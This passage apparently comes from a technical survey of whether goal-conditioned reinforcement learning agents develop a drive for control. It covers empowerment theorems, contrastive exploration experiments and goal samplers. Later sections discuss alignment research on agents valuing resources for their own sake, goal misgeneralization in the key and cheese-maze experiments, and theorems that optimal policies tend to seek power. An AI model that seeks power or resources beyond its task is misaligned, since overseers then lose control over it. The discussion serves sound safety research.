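The first average, over all goals, is the agent's ordinary performance. The second is over all pairs of goals, so it measures how well the agent does on a goal when its instructions are unrelated to that goal.

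In the building with eight rooms, a robot that always reaches the right room has a goal sensitivity of 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. A robot that goes to room 3 whatever it is told scores 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. If a robot always goes to the room after the one it was told to reach, its destination depends entirely on its instructions, but it scores 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. A high score therefore requires a robot to reach the goals it is given, not just to change its behavior when the goal changes. Goal sensitivity is never negative for agents that do at least as well on a goal when told to reach it as when told something else.

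The central theorem states that for a persistent goal and for exact timing, in a world with N states,

J = C + 1/N

where J is the average performance. The proof takes a few lines. On step K the robot is in exactly one state, so whatever it was told, its scores over all possible goals add up to 1 and average 1/N. The second average in the definition of C is therefore always 1/N, however the agent behaves. A policy that maximizes performance must also maximize goal sensitivity, and the reverse holds too.

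The relation is looser for an opportunity window. A robot on its way from cell 1 to cell 5 of the corridor passes cells 2, 3 and 4, and would also have scored on those goals. Its scores can therefore add up to more than 1, and a policy can raise its goal sensitivity by avoiding other goals on the way, even if this makes it less successful. Modirshanechi and colleagues construct a world in which the policy with the highest goal sensitivity is not the best. They also prove that such a policy falls short of the best by at most 1 − C\* · N/(N − 1), where C\* is the highest goal sensitivity possible from that state. This limit is zero in a fully controllable world.

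Universal value functions in their original form belong to this looser case, but another of the paper's results largely resolves the problem this seems to pose for the view. When the window has no deadline, the best policies among those that don't depend on the clock are also the best ones for a persistent goal, where the exact theorem holds.

To succeed at reaching goals, an agent must also make its final position carry information about its goal. For example, a robot might have to be in a particular room at an exact time, with eight rooms equally likely to be the goal. If it succeeds half the time, its final position carries between 0.6 and 2 bits of information about the goal. The minimum occurs when its failures are scattered at random over the other rooms, and the maximum when it treats the rooms as four pairs and always goes to the same room of the pair containing its goal. At 90% success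 the range is about 2.2 to 2.8 bits, and perfect success requires all 3 bits.

The last link connects goal sensitivity to Klyubin's original measure. In a deterministic world with exact timing,

Empowerment = log₂(1 + N · C\*)

The formula gives log₂(1 + 8 × 7/8) = 3 bits for the eight rooms, as before. The next table shows the results for the five-cell corridor, with a robot that has two steps and can also stand still.

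| Robot in | Cells it can end in | Highest goal sensitivity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 or 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.58 bits |
| Cell 2 or 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 bits |
| Cell 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.32 bits |

The strongest support for this view is that the score that goal-conditioned training increases equals a measure of control plus a constant. The highest value this measure can reach from a state is that state's empowerment, which is greatest in the middle of the corridor. The same idea explains why pretraining without any goals can help an agent reach goals later. One family of methods trains an agent to have many skills that an observer can tell apart by their results, and Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the control measured this way bounds the control needed to reach goals. The results used to tell skills apart must match the kind of goal the agent has to reach. Skills that follow different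 routes to the same final state are easy to tell apart by their routes, but they are useless if the agent has to be in a particular place at a particular time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that every state is a possible goal, and, in the main version, that all goals are equally likely. An appendix extends the main results to other distributions of goals. The other two assumptions are harder to relax, and many practical systems violate them, for instance when a goal specifies only a robot's position and not its speed.

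A more basic difficulty is that the theorem compares policies from the same starting state. The pseudo-reward still gives the robot in cell 1 nothing extra for moving to cell 3, where its goal sensitivity could be higher. In the theorem, "maximizing control" means making full use of the control available from the agent's current state, so it concerns effective rather than potential empowerment.

An example from Jung and colleagues shows when the second kind of maximizing would help. A goalkeeper facing a penalty stands in the middle of the goal because he doesn't yet know where the shot will go. If a goal-trained robot received its goal late, or if it kept receiving new goals and its score covered all of them, standing in the middle would raise its score and ordinary training would teach it to stand there. In the usual set-up, the robot has its goal from the first step and its score covers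 that goal alone, so standing in the middle has no such benefit.

The advantage of the middle also depends on the time limit. Given four steps instead of two, the robot can reach all five cells from any cell, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere. An agent would have reason to prefer one place to another mainly when time is short or some moves are irreversible.

The equation J = C + 1/N therefore doesn't settle whether goal-trained agents have a drive for control. If control means success at carrying out commands, these agents maximize it by definition. We can't infer from the theorem what they will do without a command, so evidence for a drive has to come from their behavior.

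### Skills and exploration without reward

The most suggestive behavior comes from an experiment in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024). It used contrastive reinforcement learning, the two-stream method that Wang and colleagues later ran with much deeper networks. Researchers usually command a range of goals, including easy ones, but Liu and colleagues commanded the same hard goal in every episode and gave the agent no rewards or demonstrations.

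The experiments used three tasks for a simulated robot arm and one maze. Random actions solved none of them in 600,000 episodes for each arm task and 400,000 for the maze. The table gives the number of episodes before the trained agent first succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
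| Put a peg into a hole | 15,895 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 |

Long before these successes, the arm learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over, pushing the block far away or knocking the peg against the box. Different runs arrived at different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. In another, it lifted the block and gently let it drop. The trained agents also performed well when the researchers moved the object by up to five centimeters at the start of an episode.

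Somebody watching this arm might well conclude that it was trying to gain control of its surroundings. It practiced one way of affecting the world after another, with no reward for any of them. It also did better than agents trained on a sequence of easy, medium and hard goals designed by people.

Several details count against that conclusion. The arm stopped exploring once it could reach its goal. Liu and colleagues counted the different positions the object had been in, and the count leveled off as the success rate rose. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had no reason to stop exploring.

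The exploration also depended on the learning algorithm. A standard algorithm given the same single goal rarely reached it, whether it used hindsight replay or a hand-designed reward for getting closer. Contrastive learning also lost the ability when one network processed the state, action and goal together instead of encoding the goal separately. If a drive for control came from learning to reach goals as such, the exploration should have depended less on the architecture.

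Liu and colleagues commanded the agent to reach a place in a maze that it could not get to, which is one of the working tests for a control drive. An agent with such a drive should have drifted toward junctions and open areas. Liu's agent instead appeared to head for the impossible goal, got stuck, and visited only a modest part of the maze. This result is weak on its own because the researchers judged it from plots of the agent's paths during training, in a single maze. It is consistent with the other details, though, because the agent behaved as if it wanted that particular goal.

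### Where the exploration comes from

Liu and colleagues said openly that they couldn't explain why their method explored so well. A year later, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offered an explanation. Write ψ(s) for the list of numbers that encodes state s as a possible goal, and φ(s, a) for the list that encodes taking action a in state s. The agent prefers actions for which the dot product of φ(s, a) and ψ(g) is large. Contrastive training pulls φ(s, a) toward the average code of the states that follow. If it succeeds, then choosing actions in this way is the same as maximizing a discounted sum of

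ψ(s) · ψ(g)

over the states that the agent goes on to visit. So the agent does have a reward after all, although no one wrote it down. It is the resemblance between the agent's current state and its goal, as measured by the agent's own codes.

Resemblance alone would leave the agent stuck at the first goal-like place it found, but the resemblance fades during training. Before training, all states have nearly the same code, so every state resembles the goal. Contrastive training separates states, and the part their codes share doesn't help with that. Because each code has a fixed length, training shrinks the shared part to make room for the differences. States that the agent visits without finding the goal therefore lose their resemblance to it, and unvisited states become relatively more attractive. Once the agent finds the goal, the training data includes it as a future state of the states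 along the route. Those states then come to resemble the goal more, and the agent returns by the same route.

Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, a classic exploration algorithm that assumes every state gives the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise. Such an agent searches a whole building only because it expects a prize in each room it hasn't checked.

The researchers tested the explanation in a version that used a table of short codes, one for each state, instead of a neural network. This version still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Before the first successes, it had most often visited the states that least resembled the goal, and afterwards the pattern reversed. When the researchers replaced the short codes with a separate number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as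 much experience. The short codes were essential because they force states to share the same few numbers.

They also changed the codes by hand. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch of one room the same code as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even on successful trips to the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the opposite of the goal's code, the agent avoided that room and took another route. They present this as a possible safety tool because it steers the agent without changing any reward.

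These interventions are the best evidence on whether the exploring agent has a general drive. The layout of the maze didn't change, so neither did the number of places the agent could reach from each state, and a preference for well-connected states should not have changed either. Instead, the agent's preferences changed with the codes, and it went out of its way to visit a patch of floor that gave it no additional options.

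In another test, the goal was a random code that belonged to no state. The agent worked its way through the four rooms, and each room came to resemble the goal less as the agent visited it. This seems different from the earlier maze, where the agent got stuck when given an impossible goal, probably because that goal was a real location with reachable neighbors. A neural network gives neighboring places similar codes, so the agent may have kept favoring places near the goal. In the four rooms, no state resembled the goal by the end. If this explanation is right, the agent then had no reason to prefer a doorway to a corner, whereas a drive for control would have made it prefer the doorway.

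Even under this explanation, the view has some support, because contrastive training gave these agents a preference that appears nowhere in their instructions and was strong enough to draw them off the direct route to their goal. A preference for well-connected states could in principle arise in a similar way, if their codes resembled the codes of many goals. But the behavior that looked most like a drive for control also depended on commanding the same goal repeatedly. When Bastankhah and colleagues drew the commanded goals uniformly at random, as the main version of the goal-sensitivity theorem assumes, the states the agent visited most continued to resemble the goal, and the agent no longer explored effectively.

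## The view that the agent gains an ability and no preference

If goal-conditioned training gives an agent only an ability, we would expect the loss of exploration seen under random goals. On this view, the agent values a place only as a step toward its current goal, so without a goal it has no preferences. The case for this view rests mostly on the training objective, which also implies an exception.

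### What the training rewards

Every term in the Bellman equation for goals contains the same goal g, so an update for the goal of reaching cell 1 doesn't depend on how easily the robot could get from its new position to any other cell. Hindsight relabeling replaces g with a different goal in every term of the update, so no value passes from one goal's column of the table to another's.

One might object that designers judge an agent on its average over all goals, and that this average could reward flexible positions even though no single goal does. In the set-up of Modirshanechi and colleagues, the agent receives its goal before its first action, whichever of the three pseudo-rewards applies. Its average score from a starting state s is

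J(s) = (1/N) · Σ J(s, g, π_g)

where π_g is the agent's behavior when its goal is g. The agent can behave differently for each goal, so it can maximize every term of the sum separately without giving anything up on the others. A flexible position would help only if the goals competed with each other, and they don't. The agent can't raise the average by picking a better s either, because the designer picks it.

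This argument is about what the objective rewards, but a neural network can learn something different. The network uses the same weights for every goal, so an update for cell 1 also shifts its estimates for cell 5, and these side effects could happen to favor the middle. Such a preference would be an estimation error, so it should shrink as the network becomes more accurate, whereas a preference that the objective rewarded should grow.

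The objective also doesn't favor one equally short route over another. A robot crossing an empty square room between opposite corners has many such routes, some along the walls and some through the middle. A purely goal-driven robot has no reason to choose the middle, so consistently choosing it would be mild evidence of a drive for control. This holds only if the routes are equally reliable. If passages sometimes get blocked, even a robot with a single goal should prefer a route with junctions, because a junction gives it another way to the same place.

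### Being in control and exerting it

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish being in control from exerting it. In their example, a trained hiker standing on a mountain peak is in control because many trails lead down, and exerts control by choosing a trail and walking down it. They build on Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which distinguished the information an agent's choices could carry into its future from the information they actually carry.

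The second quantity is effective empowerment. For a skill-conditioned policy π that starts in state s₀, it is

E_eff(π, s₀) = I^π(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

Z is a skill picked at random (for a goal-conditioned agent, a commanded goal), and S₊ is the state the agent occupies at a random later moment, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any such policy could achieve from the same state:

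E_pot(s₀) = max E_eff(π, s₀), over all policies π

An agent that pursues potential empowerment (E_pot) treats it as a reward and maximizes its discounted sum over the states the agent visits. The agent's policy takes only the state as input, not a goal or a skill. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, this policy takes a robot to the top. The policy that maximizes effective empowerment takes the robot down, by a different route for each skill.

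Potential and effective empowerment can differ widely in the corridor. As before, the robot has two steps and may stand still. If it stays in cell 3 whatever we tell it, it keeps the highest potential empowerment in the corridor, 2.32 bits, but its effective empowerment is zero. If it instead goes to whichever of the five cells we name, its effective empowerment is 2.32 bits, but it usually ends in a cell with lower potential empowerment. Potential empowerment is 2 bits in cells 2 and 4 and 1.58 bits at the ends, so after one random command the robot has 1.9 bits on average, about 0.4 bits less than if it had stayed in cell 3.

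Goal-reaching and skill learning both raise effective empowerment, and the previous view's goal sensitivity is a measure of the same kind as effective empowerment. A control drive would instead be the pursuit of potential empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* also means potential empowerment when it describes organisms that act to improve or maintain their empowerment.

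Ji and colleagues point out that skill-learning methods usually assume a fixed starting state and maximize only effective empowerment. They know of no earlier method that maximizes potential empowerment in large, continuous worlds, although many maximize effective empowerment there. If learning skills also made agents pursue potential empowerment, someone would probably have noticed by now. This is weak evidence, though, because few people have measured where skill-trained agents go when left alone.

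### A map of control that the robot doesn't follow

The corridor averages in the earlier table, which rise from 0.86 at the ends to 0.95 in cell 3, show how much control the agent has from each cell. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) first measures an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals with the same kind of average, taken over many possible reward functions, and then refines that measure.

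Suppose the robot is in cell 3, the best place on this map, and we tell it to go to cell 1. It steps left twice and finishes in one of the two worst places.

It would take very little to make the robot follow the map. In the two-stream network described earlier, the value is the dot product of a state code φ(s) and a goal code ψ(g). The average over goals is therefore

average of V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ̄

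where ψ̄ is the average of all the goal codes. If we give the network ψ̄ in place of a real goal, its output is the map of control, and a robot that picks the step leading to the highest output walks to the middle of the corridor and hovers there.

In the test that removes the goal, a blank input that happens to lie near the average will make the robot look as if it has a control drive. With a different blank, the robot may walk to one end and stay there. The test is informative only if the robot heads for the middle under many different blanks.

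### When the goal comes late

The argument that nothing rewards a flexible position assumes that the agent knows its goal from the start. Suppose instead that the robot waits for a few steps and only then learns its goal, which is equally likely to be any of the other four cells. During the wait it earns nothing. At the announcement, its prospects in cell s are

W₀(s) = Σ p(g) · V(s, g)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g. This is the average from the map of control. With k steps of waiting left, the best the robot can do is

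W_k(s) = max E[ W_(k−1)(s′) ], over the available actions

This equation has no goal in it because the robot doesn't have one yet. It defines an ordinary value function over states, whose only reward is the average at the end of the wait. The best policy is to walk to cell 3 and wait there, as the goalkeeper does before a penalty.

The benefit of moving early depends on how urgent the goals are. With γ = 0.9, a robot that moves from cell 1 to cell 3 before its goal is announced raises its expected score from 0.86 to 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the same move raises it only from 0.985 to 0.995. A deadline has a larger effect. If the robot has two steps to reach its goal and doesn't discount, it always succeeds from cell 3 but succeeds only half the time from cell 1.

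The best waiting place also depends on which goals are likely. Suppose cell 1 is the goal 80% of the time and each other cell 5% of the time, and the robot scores 1 if it is already at its goal. With γ = 0.9, it should now wait in cell 2, where its expected score is 0.986, rather than in cell 3, where it is 0.915. The robot is staying close to the goals it expects rather than seeking control in general, and this looks like a preference for control only when all goals are equally likely.

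Still, while waiting, the robot seeks a well-placed state that no commanded goal requires, so it meets the definition of a control drive. Ordinary reward is enough to produce such a drive. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2019 paper discussed under the next view, reaches the related conclusion that keeping options open tends to be optimal across many possible rewards.

The view that the agent gains only an ability holds for agents that know their goal throughout, but not for agents that learn to prepare for goals they don't yet have. How people train an agent determines which kind it is.

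### Training with delayed, changing or hidden goals

A goal that may change partway through an episode is an intermediate case. If there is a chance q after each step that a new random goal replaces the old one, an agent that accounts for this should replace V(s′, g) in its update with

(1 − q) · V(s′, g) + q · V̄(s′)

where V̄(s′) is the average over goals. When q is zero, this is ordinary goal-conditioned training. As q grows, the map of control has more influence on the robot's choices. A tiny q is enough to break a tie between two equally short routes, and a larger one can justify a detour.

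However, changing the goals isn't enough. The learning rule must also include the second term, which the standard rules leave out. Even Kaelbling's DG-learning, which handles changing goals, optimizes only for the current one, so a delivery robot using it treats every order as its last. Hindsight replay has the same effect. A robot trained either way learns how to carry a parcel to the end of the corridor, but not where to wait for the next one.

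Most published set-ups don't change the goal during an episode anyway. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes a general training loop in which the program resets the environment, observes the starting state and picks a goal before the agent acts. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), each agent also selects a goal at the start of each episode. The reset removes another possible source of a drive. A robot that finishes in an awkward corner is no worse off, because the next episode starts somewhere else.

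Ji and colleagues analyze a process that never ends or resets, in which the agent draws a new skill at random moments. They measure how much the first skill controls everything that follows. On 8-by-8 grids divided by a wall, this control was highest at the opening in the wall, and the map of control across the grid closely resembled the map for a single skill. The result identifies the states that an agent would have reason to seek if its skills kept changing, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained an agent that seeks them.

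An agent that never learns the goal is in the position of the waiting robot for the whole episode. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, analyze a robot that assists a person whose goal it can't see. The person's goal stays fixed for a window of time, but the robot has to act in a way that suits all the candidates. One measure it could use, which they take from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham, is

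I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Here C(s, g) is the chance that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, discounted for delay, and ζ ≥ 1 sets how much reliability matters. Suppose one room gives the person a 100% chance of achieving each of two goals, and another gives them a 50% chance at each of four. Both rooms score 1 bit when ζ = 1, but raising ζ to 2 lowers the second room's score to 0 and leaves the first unchanged.

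A robot that maximizes this quantity seeks well-placed states for the person it assists, and its designers chose the measure deliberately. This example is therefore not evidence that goal-reaching produces a drive by itself. It does show that when the goal is hidden, an average over goals is the natural thing to maximize. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that this measure, or any other they study, is a safe objective on its own.

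### Preparing for an unknown task

If an agent did learn to prepare for unknown goals, it might seek empowerment. Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment helps with a wide range of tasks, and Ji and colleagues set out to prove a version of this. They ask where an agent should go if it expects a "soon-to-be-specified task".

Their first theorem makes precise the idea that empowered states are central. From a starting state s₀, each policy the agent could follow produces some probability distribution p over future states. Let P(s₀) be the set of all these distributions. Then

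E_pot(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p ‖ q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The formula finds the compromise distribution q that is least bad for every future the agent could bring about, and then measures how far the most distant of these futures lies from it. For example, a robot in cell 3 with two steps can make any of the five cells its certain destination. The best compromise gives each cell a probability of 1/5, and every certain destination differs from that by log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. This is the robot's empowerment, as in the earlier table.

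The central state in this sense may differ from the physical center. In a grid of 25 squares, Ji and colleagues placed a key at the top of a hallway, and the agent needed it to enter part of the grid. The agent that pursued potential empowerment started at the bottom, went up past the center to fetch the key, and came back to the center. In the grids with a wall, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each room with the shorter horizon (γ = 0.5), and highest around the door with the longer one (γ = 0.95).

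A second result explains why doors score well. Committing to one skill can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a future state, and potential empowerment equals the largest such reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale. At a junction with eight rooms, an agent that picks a direction at random needs eight attempts on average to reach a particular room, while one that commits to the right direction needs one. The reduction is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

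The theorem about unknown tasks works as follows. The agent learns a set of skills from s₀ without any reward. A reward for each state then comes from a bell curve centered on zero, independently of the other states, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. Let J be its average earnings over all such rewards. Ji and colleagues prove that

J ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c · √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The right-hand side is about half the information that the skills carry about the future, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). So a state with high potential empowerment guarantees at least a certain ability to adapt. In small test worlds, this lower bound was close to the agent's actual reward when the agent had firm control over a few outcomes, and it became looser as the number of outcomes grew.

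A guaranteed minimum does not rank states, and a state with more empowerment can be a worse place to wait. This can happen even in a very small world, as in this example, with numbers slightly adapted from theirs. From one state, the robot can go to either of two rooms with certainty. From another, it can aim for any of three rooms and succeeds 80% of the time, otherwise landing in one of the other two at random. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. But if each room's reward comes from the same standard bell curve, the robot can expect to earn 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second, because having a third room to choose from adds more reward than the imperfect aim loses.

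The guarantee fails in continuous worlds. A robot that can stop precisely at any of 1,024 points within a millimeter has up to 10 bits of empowerment, but if rewards vary smoothly across the floor, all those points are worth nearly the same. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be infinite while the benefit for adaptation is arbitrarily small.

The guarantee also depends on rewards that treat all states alike. When rewards are more likely to vary in some directions than in others, the guarantee shrinks, and it can reach zero if the agent's skills control only things that never affect the reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find the same problem in assistance. A robot that maximizes a person's empowerment can choose an interface with many irrelevant settings over one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. In their simulations of random one-step worlds, empowerment and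 the ability to achieve goals tended to rise together, but the two measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

These limits make it less likely that goal-conditioned training would produce a preference for empowerment itself. A robot that learned to prepare for goals that arrive late would learn to prepare for the goals it had received during training. It would fetch a key only if its goals had often been behind locked doors.

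### Who picks the goals when nobody commands them

Some agents choose their own goals when nobody gives them any. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, calls such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". An autotelic agent needs both a goal-conditioned policy and a goal sampler, which selects a goal for each episode. More advanced autotelic agents also learn how to represent goals, which goals are valid and how to tell whether they have reached one.

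A sampler can pick goals at random, but designers usually want the agent to practice where it learns most. Some samplers choose goals of medium difficulty, which the agent reaches some of the time. When an outcome depends on luck, the agent can get stuck practicing a goal it will never master. Other samplers measure learning progress by how much the agent's success rate on a goal is changing, and choose goals where it is. One version multiplies this progress by the agent's failure rate, so that the agent doesn't keep practicing what it already does well.

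These rules do create preferences without commands, but not for well-placed states. An agent that seeks learning progress goes where its control is improving and stops favoring those places once it has mastered them. In the five-cell corridor, a robot that had mastered every cell would make no further progress anywhere, so its sampler would not favor cell 3 over cell 1.

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, designed a sampler that favors states the agent has rarely visited. They start from the mutual information between the goal G and the state S that the agent reaches, and split it into two parts:

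I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The sampler raises the first term by setting more varied goals, and the policy reduces the second by reaching them reliably, so that the goal can be inferred from the final state. The sampler collects states the agent has recently reached and weights each by its estimated frequency raised to a negative power between −1 and 0. If the robot's last stops were in cells 1 to 5 in the proportions 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, a power of −0.5 makes the proportions for the next goals about 30, 26, 18, 15 and 11%. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this process leads to a uniform choice among all the states the agent can reach, even if nobody knows beforehand which states those are.

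With this sampler, a physical robot learned to open a door in about five hours, from camera images and without a reward for opening it. The sampler favored an open door as a goal because the robot had rarely seen one, and this bias would fade once open doors were as familiar as closed ones. An observer could easily mistake the robot's behavior for a desire to gain access to new places. In the corridor, the same sampler would send the robot to the ends as often as to the middle. It increases the control the robot exerts but gives it no reason to hold on to a good position.

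*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) comes closest to giving the agent a preference for control, because it screens out candidate goals that the agent can't influence. It estimates how well the agent would do if it tried to bring something about and how well it would do if it tried to avoid it. If the two estimates are the same, the agent can't influence the outcome. For example, a taxi can't change its passenger's destination, and a timer advances whatever the agent does, so neither should become a goal. The method favors things the agent can control, but it doesn't favor states from which the agent could control many of them, as a drive for control would.

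A designer could add a real drive to the goal sampler with one rule that selects the state with the highest average value whenever there is nothing else to do. The policy would pursue this goal like any other, and deleting the rule would end the behavior. So if an autotelic agent keeps returning to central states, researchers can look for the cause by keeping its policy and replacing its sampler. If the tendency disappears, it was not part of the goal-reaching skill.

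Whether the agent has the drive then depends partly on how we define "the agent". The survey notes that many existing systems count as autotelic if we include the goal sampler in the agent, and as ordinary goal-conditioned agents if we don't. One example is Agent57, an Atari-playing program that chooses how to balance exploration and game score at the start of each episode. Its creators didn't describe this balance as a goal, but it could be seen as one, according to the survey.

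Learned goal samplers are harder to judge. In some systems, the sampler is itself a policy, rewarded for proposing goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. If its reward covered many goals in a row, with no resets between them, the reasoning about late goals would apply to the sampler. Goals that left the robot well placed for the next ones would earn the sampler more reward, so it could learn to favor the middle of the corridor, even though the policy that pursues the goals still had no preference.

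## The view that useful states become valued for their own sake

The argument that training gives an agent an ability but not a preference rests on what the training objective rewards. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry that an agent may also learn to value a state for its own sake because that state helps with many goals. A robot that valued the junction of a building in this way would go there even when it had no goal to reach, and it would keep going there after someone had bricked up the doors and the junction was no longer useful.

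### How a means could become an end

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the rule of thumb that, all else equal, an agent is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could keep reinforcing the agent for acquiring resources until it pursues this as a goal. They compare this to people, who evolved a desire for social approval because approval correlated with reproductive success. More varied training would remove many accidental correlations, such as one between reward and the color of the training room's walls, but resources would still correlate with reward because they help the agent complete many tasks.

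Their example of a means pursued too far comes from a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. An agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. The agent may have come to value keys for their own sake, or it may have expected the extra keys to be useful because it had never encountered a useless one. More training with surplus keys would help separate the two explanations, because a mistaken expectation should fade, while a preference for keys themselves might not.

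*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) extends this idea to what a hypothetical advanced AI system might come to want. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Learning important things is often useful, so the system might develop curiosity as a drive. It might also come to want resources for their own sake, or to dislike repetition, because repetitive situations are often traps.

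The forecast's main experimental example is a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When researchers moved it, the network went past the cheese to the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" had worked equally well in training, so something about the network must have made the second easier to learn. Kokotajlo concedes that predicting such preferences is more an art than a science. The three forecasters gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that goals of this broad kind would feature prominently in the system's behavior. Those figures also cover proxies unrelated to control, such as increasing a score counter.

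In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner (2022) argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become what the agent wants. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot has no particular reason to start caring about the reward signal. By the same reasoning, an agent could develop a habit of going to junctions even if it is never rewarded for being at one.

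Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q(s, a, g) instead relies on predictions, which further experience should correct. DDPG, the algorithm in the original robot-arm experiments, blurs this distinction because it trains a policy network alongside its value estimates, and habits could form in that network. In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano agreed that reinforcement learning probably doesn't produce pure optimizers of anything, but doubted the particular departures Turner described.

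It is also unclear what part of a network would hold such a value. A reader of Turner's *Intrinsic power seeking* objected that we can't keep assigning desires to smaller and smaller parts until we reach single neurons. Turner replied, in the reader's paraphrase, that the parts only carry out pieces of the algorithm and that the desire for power belongs to the whole agent.

### From many goals to one preference

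Ngo and colleagues expect their analysis to carry over to some goal-conditioned systems, but they leave those systems out of scope. For an agent with a universal value function, the argument would need three steps:

1. Some states score well under most goals.
2. The network saves capacity by storing what those scores have in common only once.
3. The stored quantity then influences the agent's choices whatever its goal is.

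The corridor averages support the claim about scores, and traffic follows the same pattern. Of all trips between two different cells, 80% start in, end in or cross cell 3, compared with 40% for cell 1.

Storage is a more speculative matter. We can split any table of action values into two parts:

Q(s, a, g) = B(s, a) + D(s, a, g)

B is the average over goals, and D is the part specific to goal g. If a network could store only one number per state and action, training to minimize squared error would set that number to B, because the average gives the smallest total squared error across goals. Training therefore somewhat favors learning B when a network is short of capacity. The maze network of Schaul and colleagues may have learned something similar, since its third number seemed to separate the inside of a room from its corners.

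Ngo and colleagues suggest that networks may favor goals with fewer restrictions because these are simpler to represent. This is the nearest support for the view in the alignment literature. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". Similarly, "go to the junction" is simpler than "go to the junction if the goal lies beyond it". The suggestion is a reason to look for the effect in goal-conditioned networks, but Ngo and colleagues did not test it on them.

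The last step is the weakest. Storing B does no harm if the network also stores D accurately, because the two add up to the correct value. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and its goal is cell 1, with γ = 0.9 as before.

| | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Average over goals, B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Specific to goal 1, D | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Correct value, B + D | 1 | 0.81 |

B favors the step right, toward the middle, but D outweighs it. If the network learned B perfectly but only a fraction of D, the robot would still go left unless that fraction fell below about 30%. The robot could step the wrong way only here and at the mirror-image position at the other end of the corridor.

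The pull toward the middle would be much stronger for an unfamiliar goal. If the network has learned nothing specific about a goal, its estimates depend only on B, and the robot walks to cell 3. In the test with an unreachable goal, this would look like a control drive. However, in the one maze where Liu and colleagues tried something similar, the agent headed for the goal. Like other estimation errors, the pull should fade with practice.

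Ngo and colleagues' own rule of thumb also gives reason for doubt. In the corridor, being in cell 3 goes with success on 80% of trips, but following the command goes with success on all of them. Hindsight relabeling adds examples in which the robot succeeds by ending up in a corner. For the robot to learn to value the middle instead of following the command, valuing the middle would have to be simpler to learn by enough to make up for its worse fit. Kokotajlo lists a related objection, that goals such as gaining resources are rather specific compared with the other proxies an agent could learn.

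### Theorems about seeking power

Several mathematical results bear on the claim that useful states accompany success. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* covers agents that act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop that requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, since trained agents are rarely optimal.

A simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings illustrates the idea. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end with a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry, so he goes left and dies. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes him go right. For every set of utilities that sends him to his death, these swaps give two sets that keep him alive.

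A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it like this. The theorem compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B. If every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these rearranged settings are the same, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A within each family of rearrangements. A procedure can be retargetable without being sensible. For example, one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not.

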